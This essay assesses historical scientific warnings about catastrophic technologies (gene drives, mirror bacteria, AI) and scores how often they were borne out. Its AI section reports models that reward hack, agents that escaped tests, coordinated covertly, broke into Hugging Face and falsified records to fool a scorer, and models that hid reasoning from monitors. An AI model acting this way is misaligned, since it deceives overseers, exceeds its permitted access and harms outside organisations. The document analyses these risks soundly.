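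Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes Esvelt's reason for caution: "if you screw up, it affects the whole world". Publishing early was also risky because it told everyone about the idea, but other people were already close to it. In March 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in San Diego, who had independently arrived at a similar method, reported a genetic change in fruit flies that about 97% of offspring inherited. That summer they joined Esvelt and more than twenty others in recommending at least two kinds of barrier for every such experiment. For example, a laboratory might keep the insects behind physical barriers and work in a region where escaped insects could not survive.

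Esvelt later decided that his first proposals had been too bold. In 2014 he and his colleagues had suggested using drives against invasive animals, such as the rats that kill native birds on islands. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, argued against using standard drives for conservation. A drive meant to remove the possums that are pests in New Zealand could reach Australia, where they are native. A modelling study that Esvelt and colleagues published in 2018 supported this argument. It found that resistance could stop a drive from taking over completely, but that even the least effective drives then known would probably invade most connected populations after a small release. Esvelt still thought malaria might justify a standard drive, and according to Ornes his laboratory now works on drives that spread locally and then stop.

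Experiments have confirmed that gene drives are powerful. In 2018 researchers in London put a drive that makes females sterile into caged populations of a malaria mosquito. It spread to every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out.

In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each proposal separately. Two months earlier, Burkina Faso had stopped the work of Target Malaria, a research project that aims to use gene drives, soon after the project released modified mosquitoes without gene drives.

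The hazard remains untested, because no one is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The cage experiments show that a drive can spread, but not what it would do to an ecosystem. The response has been proportionate, since the laboratory precautions have been a small burden, there has been no known escape, and research against malaria has continued in most places. The problem of consent is still unsolved, because one country can approve a release that its neighbours will have to live with.

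### How a mirror bacterium could escape notice

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of most of them. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. On its own it would work just like an ordinary bacterium, but its molecules would not fit those of other living things, much as a left hand does not fit a right-hand glove.

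Immune systems depend on this sort of fit. The first line of defence uses receptors that bind to typical pieces of bacteria, and nearly all of those pieces are handed, as *Microbial Primer* explains. If the receptors do not bind, they trigger no response. The second line makes antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he was not worried at first, because antibodies can recognise almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps that come before antibodies are made. To start a full antibody response, immune cells normally chop up a foreign protein and display the pieces, but their enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins.

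Predators of bacteria would also have trouble with mirror cells. Viruses that attack bacteria have to attach to them and then use their machinery, and neither step would work on a mirror cell. Amoebas and other microbes that eat bacteria might have difficulty digesting mirror ones. With fewer predators, mirror bacteria could persist in soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops.

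### From grant proposal to warning

Scientists had noticed the danger long before they took it seriously. After a team made the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. For years others saw the same property as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says that Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, imagined mirror life as a system that would not interact with the rest of nature.

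In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. Ephraim Anderson had found the same gap in the plasmid group at Asilomar. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million towards designing, building and safely using mirror cells.

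Esvelt began looking into the risks at about the same time, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was studying biological catastrophes. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared one of the 2019 grants. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have been the first to see the danger.

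In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had started out sceptical, but that they now could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The authors included Esvelt, Church, Glass and Thomas Inglesby. Inglesby had helped estimate the risks of influenza research ten years before.

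They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They considered weakened strains, the solution of 1975, inadequate because such a strain could evolve or somebody could deliberately remove its safeguards. Removing them would be fairly easy once the hard work of making the first cell was done. Mirror medicines and vaccines could protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat every ecosystem. They did not want to restrict mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, since these may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

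### The critics

According to slides from a workshop at the US National Academies, the feared hazards mostly depend on two assumptions, that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise it. Critics have disputed both assumptions and the idea that mirror bacteria could compete at all.

- **Immunity.** David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Some ordinary bacteria also have coats made of mirror amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that the body can make antibodies against them. It concludes that mammals would not be "completely defenseless", but that this partial response would be a poor thing to rely on.
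- **Treatment.** Perrin adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. That would help patients in hospital, but not wild animals or forests.
- **Survival.** Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept that this is a handicap, but some nutrients have no handedness, and having few predators might make up for slower growth.

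The critics have shown only that the worst outcome is far from certain. For a harm this large, they would need to show that it is very unlikely.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China thinks mirror life is far beyond present science and fears for the useful research that leads toward it. The dispute now centers on the mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins. Zhu wants to make one because it could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. Adamala would stop short of making one because she thinks the step from there to a living cell would be fairly direct. Zhu called for an effort to bring the two sides closer in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025).

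### What scientific bodies decided

Most official bodies have accepted the main recommendation but put off deciding exactly which research to restrict. A UK government roundtable, summarised in *Mirror life* (2025), wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe.

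In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* called catastrophic harm plausible and saw few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international "red lines" well before the technology is possible. But *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes speakers still presenting the economic benefits of making mirror organisms alongside the dangers.

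RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention will not work without China and that secrecy is not feasible, because the materials and skills are available around the world. Szilard's 1939 approach of keeping findings secret would therefore not work for mirror life. Governments have less reason to race for a mirror bacterium than they had for an atomic bomb, because using it as a weapon would endanger their own people and crops, although that might not deter a terrorist.

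The hazard posed by mirror bacteria remains an open question. The response to the warning has been appropriate so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria, while research on mirror molecules continues.

### Cheap to heed, hard to score

The warning about mirror bacteria persuaded people quickly, partly because they had little to give up. No company sold the bacteria, no patients were waiting for them, and only a few laboratories had grants to work towards making them. Chemists can already make many of the useful mirror-image molecules without a living cell. Heritable editing was harder to stop by 2025 because it had investors and parents who hoped to use it.

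Even a small chance of disaster justifies a precaution that gives up so little. If escaped mirror bacteria would kill a billion people, and the chance of this were one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths. The precaution would mean losing some grants and a possible way to make drugs that may have other sources. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, but the warning is based on a known mechanism, and specialists who tried to refute it could not.

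The warning about mirror life will be much harder to judge later. If everyone heeds it, no mirror cell will ever exist, and the outcome will not show whether the danger was real. The NIH team could test the fear of 1971 by feeding altered bacteria to mice, because the virus they used was already common in mice. A similar test for mirror life would require first creating a mirror organism. Estimates of when mirror life will become possible range from ten to thirty years, so the absence of a disaster by 2036 would not show that the warning was wrong.

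Researchers can still test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, offers grants for studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. If immune cells detect mirror molecules well, one of the two main suppositions is wrong and the case for a ban is much weaker. If they don't, the case is stronger, but there would still be no proof of what mirror bacteria would do in a forest or a city.

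The warning is also easy to heed only while the ban is narrow. Researchers would lose almost nothing now from a ban on finished mirror cells, but it might come too late to stop the last steps toward making them. Banning mirror ribosomes would leave a wider safety margin, but Zhu and others would have to give up a tool they are already trying to build.

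## Artificial intelligence, 1951–2026

Biologists could agree quickly about mirror bacteria because hardly anyone was trying to make them, but companies are racing to build the most capable AI models. Many of the latest warnings about AI come from staff at two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American and may each be worth more than a trillion dollars. The earliest warnings came from mathematicians with no commercial interest in the technology.

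In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, whose work underlies the modern computer, considered what would follow if people could build thinking machines. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted by AI Impacts). Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied automatic control, described a more specific danger in *Science* in 1960. A machine pursues the goal people give it, which may not be the one they intended. If it also works faster than they can follow, they may discover the difference too late to stop it.

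I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The better machine could then design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought somebody would probably build the first such machine before 2000. His paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building one soon. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

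### From GPT-2 to a call for a ban

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable news stories by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI released only a small version at first, because its researchers feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and released a copy of similar size.

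The fear was not borne out for GPT-2, which caused no known large-scale harm once anyone could download it. The staged release was still appropriate because it gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and delayed other researchers by nine months at most.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. No moratorium followed, and Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced a new AI company that July.

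In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but it did not commit them to any action. They did not sign a stronger statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

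### The warnings of 2026

By early 2026, AI companies were using some of their models to help build new ones. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) linked a round of warnings that February to evidence of this, including a model that had helped train itself.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

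Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This may help explain why its eventual 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the moment when AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

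In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they should reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful.

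Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and he said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers still had no reliable way to align AI systems and that concern rose with seniority among employees.

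Amodei also changed his position in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of models more capable than the one involved, but no better aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He still defended his opposition to a pause in 2023. He wrote that models at that time could hardly act or deceive, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

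The most alarming report has the least public evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was solvable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company's reply denied the problem, but outsiders cannot check how bad it is because the sources are anonymous and the test results are unpublished.

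### Six claims to check

The phrase "the AI warning" covers several predictions, some of which can come true without the others. Six can be checked separately.

| Claim | An early warning | Hazard verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mass disinformation | OpenAI, 2019 | Open |
| Systems that game their goals or deceive | Wiener, 1960 | Borne out |
| Dangerous hacking ability | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Borne out |
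| Agents leaving test environments | Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Borne out |
| AI speeding up AI research | Good, 1965 | Borne out |
| Human extinction | Signatories of the May 2023 statement | Open |

The four claims that came true concern abilities and behaviour. They have done some damage to real organisations, but nothing close to a catastrophe.

**Mass disinformation.** The March 2023 letter repeated OpenAI's 2019 fear that machines would flood the public with falsehoods. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in *Science*. They found that conversations with later chatbots shifted political opinions, and that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

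It is much less clear that such fakes have changed events outside experiments. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive content in the others cheaply without AI. Nobody can rerun an election without the fakes, so even a large effect would be hard to prove.

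**Systems that game their goals or deceive.** A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned Wiener's worry into a research topic. Its example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own camera. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. It arises because developers train models by trial and error, rewarding results that score well. A model that finds a way to score well without doing the task gets the same reward, so training reinforces that behaviour. Three of the paper's six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, signed the July 2026 statement.

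OpenAI's July incident was reward hacking on a large scale. The company had given its models a set of hacking problems, a few of which may have been impossible, and a lot of time to solve them. Forlini (2026) summarises the investigations in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. About 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They spent most of their effort trying to make those answers look honest to the automatic scorer, including by altering the records of what they had done. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

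Some accounts made this sound stranger than it was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, but he called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" in a post quoted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). Wiener's warning applies whether or not machines have minds, because a machine without one can still pursue the wrong goal and falsify the evidence.

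This may be getting harder to detect. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a false account for whoever is monitoring them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and other organisations, predicted in February 2018 that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and put them within reach of more people. By September 2026 OpenAI had classed the hacking ability of its Astra model as "critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release Astra widely but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

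More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also warned in a letter that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for attacks of this kind. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reproduces part of the letter. Some of the companies sell security products, so the letter is weaker evidence than the break-ins, in which models entered the systems of companies that had no part in the tests.

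None of the large attacks on public services that people fear have been confirmed. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He describes this as something models could become capable of, so tests of the models could refute him even though the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not.

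**Agents leaving test environments.** Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued in 1993 that people could not keep a machine confined for long if it thought much faster than they did. Anthropic reported incidents similar to OpenAI's in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model gained access to an outside organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in all. That is about one run in 23,500. The rate is low, but a company could expect more than forty break-ins in a million such runs.

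METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including attempts to create fake identities online, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Not all of these were escapes, since the institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model access to the internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

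Sceptics blame the people who ran the tests. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributed the incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. The testers had also deliberately relaxed safeguards, and the models were still working on their assigned tests. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its own incidents. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but they had been given it by mistake, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real.

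This is a fair account of most of Anthropic's cases, but the oldest of the three models continued after recognising that the systems were real. It fits OpenAI's incident less well, because those agents found their own way out and tried to hide what they had done. A warning that confinement will fail is still correct when human error causes the failure, as it did in the laboratory accidents with influenza and SARS.

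Good's loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, has begun, at least in its first stage. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

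The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research speed, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computers and interpret results. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55), so it runs only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei's statement that progress has become drastically faster is more direct evidence, though he runs one of the companies. Staff at rival firms described the same trend in July, which makes his statement more believable.

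An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating after an initial speedup. If the first generation of models takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series would fit into two years. If each generation takes as long as the last, because the next improvement is harder to find or needs more chips, progress continues but does not accelerate. The companies' evidence shows that AI is helping, but it does not yet show which of these two patterns the field is following, so it remains unclear whether an explosion will occur.

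No experiment can test the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and the people who make it disagree about the odds by a factor of nearly a hundred. AI Impacts quotes two self-described optimists who put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. It also quotes the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a powerful AI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. In AI Impacts' own 2022 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI.

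AI researchers have no agreed calculation like the one physicists could make in 1942, when they compared how fast burning air would gain and lose heat. They use numbers to express how worried they are, and the spread between those numbers is a good reason not to treat any one as a measurement. Still, Hubinger's figure of 10% is more than 30,000 times the risk at which Compton, in Pearl Buck's account, would have stopped the atomic bomb.

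### A normal technology?

Kapoor and Narayanan have developed the most thorough argument against expecting a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world and were still "normal" in their sense. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own. The argument has several parts:

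1. **Inventions spread slowly.** Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate the invention of a method from the later stages, in which companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and institutions adapt. Factories needed decades to reorganise around electric motors.
2. **Test scores mislead.** A model can pass an examination without being useful in a job, because a product has to be reliable, and the rest of the job has to fit around it.
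3. **Power has to be earned.** Before people let an AI system make important decisions, it must work well on less important ones. A system that takes its instructions too literally would fail there and go no further.
4. **Safety depends on the surroundings.** The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so people can add protection outside it, by limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

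In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that published estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but for extinction by AI there are no past cases and no accepted theory.

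Employment still gave this view some support in May 2026. In an essay that calls their work some of the best writing on AI, the journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish.

The view is most convincing about the economy and least convincing about the AI companies themselves. A hospital or a bank may take years to adopt a new model, but the company that built it can start using it the same day, as Anthropic did with Model 2. If the danger comes from AI that builds better AI, most of the slow stages don't apply. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar reply, and predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would overturn any list of things AI cannot do. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that even a technology with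 gradual effects can be unlike earlier ones.

The third part of the argument also looks weaker after July, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses these incidents and is meant as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The incidents do support Kapoor and Narayanan's fourth point, since better barriers and closer monitoring would have stopped most of the harm, whatever goals the models were pursuing.

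Other sceptics doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build one, that larger versions of today's language models will not be enough, and that self-improvement is an old futurist's story used to skip over the missing steps. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examined the steps in Good's chain and found that none had been observed, including sustained self-improvement and misalignment too persistent to correct.

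El Louadi's finding was reasonable in December 2025, but a year later at least the first link looks different. Newport is right that no one has a recipe for superintelligence. Yet Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for more than 150 years. A model can do that and still be far from superhuman at everything, but it is now hard to be confident about what the next models won't be able to do.

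Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates what people who expect superintelligence soon claim about where AI is heading from what they claim about how fast and how far it will go. The evidence of 2026 supports them on direction, but the sceptics could still turn out to be right about speed and scale.

### Warnings that suit the companies

Sceptics have suspected for years that AI companies talk about catastrophe partly because it makes their products seem powerful, which appeals to investors. O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Strict rules might also suit large companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype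 and of seeking rules that favour it.

These critics can point to much in the companies' conduct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the 28 July statement, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra. Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and has since sold them.

But the charge does not fit all the warnings. Turing, Wiener and Good had no company to promote. Coxon gave up his job and, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), denied that his post was a "marketing stunt". Mills's sources spoke against their employers' interests, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. A company that wants to impress investors would also be unlikely to announce that its models had attacked another firm and that it had taken a week to notice.

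Doubts about motives are a reason to look for better evidence, and some exists. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of one week. The British institute's findings came from its own tests. This evidence would be credible even if the chief executives had written all their essays to promote their companies. Edward Lanphier's company also stood to gain from his 2015 warning about edited embryos, and the warning was correct. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that the chief executives' calls to slow down may be self-serving and the danger may still be real.

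### What the companies did about it

The response to the warnings was too weak, at least until the summer of 2026. This is true whether or not AI could cause extinction. Researchers had predicted gaming, hacking and escape years earlier, and simple precautions against all three would have delayed little work. Yet OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the people running the July test, and Anthropic had not checked that its contractor's test environment was cut off from the internet. Amodei objected to the pause of 2023 on the grounds that nobody would have known what to do with the time. That may be a good argument against stopping all training then, but companies could have built better barriers and monitoring without stopping anything.

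After July, OpenAI and Anthropic also suspended some tests and tightened their monitoring. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, and Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. But an August report from Anthropic concluded that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as the company followed its stated safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies still decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to train or use.

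Some insiders now want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not prevent another incident like the one in July, when an unreleased OpenAI research prototype led the attack.

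## How often the alarms were right

AI companies were slow to act on warnings that came true, as governments had been with the nuclear arms race and health officials with antibiotic resistance. But scientists' warnings that the atmosphere could catch fire and that gut bacteria could cause tumours were mistaken. The table lists all nineteen warnings, with a verdict on each.

| Year | Feared harm | Request | What happened | Hazard | Response |
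|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Atomic bombs (Szilard) | Keep neutron results secret | Physicists published; secrecy began in 1940 | Borne out | Too weak |
| 1942 | A bomb ignites the atmosphere | Check by calculation | Theorists did so before the first test | Not borne out | Fitting |
| 1945 | Nuclear arms race (Franck Report) | Demonstrate the bomb, then seek international control | No demonstration; control failed | Borne out | Too weak |
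| 1945 | Penicillin-resistant infections (Fleming) | Use large enough doses | No global plan until 2015 | Borne out | Too weak |
| 1949 | Mass killing with hydrogen bombs | Do not build them | Both superpowers built them | Open | Too weak |
| 1958 | Harm from fallout (Sakharov, Pauling) | Stop nuclear tests | 1963 ban on all but underground tests | Borne out | Fitting, but late |
| 1974 | Escape of engineered bacteria | Pause two types of experiment | Seven-month pause, then rules that NIH relaxed | Not borne out | Fitting |
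| 1975 | Engineered biological weapons | Ban military use by treaty | Asilomar did not take it up | Open | Too weak |
| 1986 | Runaway self-replicating machines | Build no free-living replicators | Safer designs; no restrictions | Not borne out | Fitting |
| 1998 | Animal viruses spreading from transplants | Moratorium | Trials one at a time, with monitoring | Open | Fitting |
| 1999 | A collider destroys the Earth | Check its safety | Expert reviews, then 25 years of operation | Not borne out | Fitting |
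| 2001 | Deliberate misuse of the mousepox method | None specific | Contributed to a US advisory board | Open | Not judged |
| 2005 | Messages into space attract a hostile civilisation | Consult internationally first | No agreement; transmissions continued | Open | Too weak |
| 2014 | Pandemic from a modified virus | Curtail experiments until someone assesses the risk | Funding pause to 2017, suspension in 2025, ban in 2026 | Open | Too weak to 2024, then excessive; ban too new to judge |
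| 2014 | Gene drives alter wild species | Public discussion and laboratory barriers | Researchers adopted barriers | Open | Fitting |
| 2015 | Hidden damage from heritable gene editing | Make no edited babies | Three edited children born | Borne out | Too weak |
| 2019 | GPT-2 spreads fake news and spam | Release it in stages | OpenAI did so over nine months | Not borne out | Fitting |
| 2023 | AI catastrophe (first warnings 1951) | Pause for six months | No pause | Open | Too weak to mid-2026 |
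| 2024 | Mirror bacteria | Do not make them | Nobody is known to be trying | Open | Fitting so far |

AI appears twice because GPT-2 was a single program whose effects people could soon observe, while the broader warning is about systems that companies are still building. Four of the six claims in the broader warning have come true, but it still counts as open here because its central catastrophe has neither happened nor been ruled out. The 2023 warnings had some political effect, though companies remained free to train whatever AI they liked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that 28 countries signed a 2023 declaration about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and that Britain and the United States set up institutes to study AI safety.

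### Five out of nine

Insiders raised eighteen alarms, not counting the collider scare, which outsiders raised. Nine are still open. Of the nine that are settled, five (56%) were borne out.

Nine cases are too few to pin down a rate. Even if only 30% of such alarms were right in the long run, about one set of nine in ten would contain five or more correct ones. A 95% interval shows which long-run rates are compatible with the count. For small samples, statisticians often use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

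(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 5/9 and *n* = 9, the interval runs from 27% to 81%.

The formula gives the range of long-run rates that would make the observed share unsurprising. If the true rate were 27%, the standard error, which measures how much the share typically varies between samples of nine, would be √(0.27 × 0.73 / 9), or about 15 percentage points. The observed 56% is 29 points higher, or 1.96 standard errors, so 27% is only just compatible with the count and is the lower limit. The same reasoning gives the upper limit.

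Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes the cases are independent, random draws from a larger population of alarms. Szilard had a hand in two of the five correct alarms, so the cases are not independent, and nobody selected them at random.

### Doubtful cases and separate claims

Four of the nine settled cases could reasonably have been left out or judged differently. Fleming gave a mild warning about a problem that other bacteriologists had already seen. Heritable editing has caused the genetic damage scientists warned of but, as far as anyone knows, not the illness. Drexler feared machines that nobody knew how to build, and a replicator made on purpose might still be dangerous. GPT-2 was one early program, and the wider question of AI disinformation is open.

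Without these four, three of the five remaining alarms were right (60%, interval 23% to 88%). Adding the collider back to the original count makes it five of ten (50%, interval 24% to 76%). The estimate stays near one half either way, but the samples are too small for this to be very reassuring.

A single warning can contain several predictions. Scoring each one separately shows which came true and which failed.

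| Warning | Came true | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Fission bombs | A German bomb |
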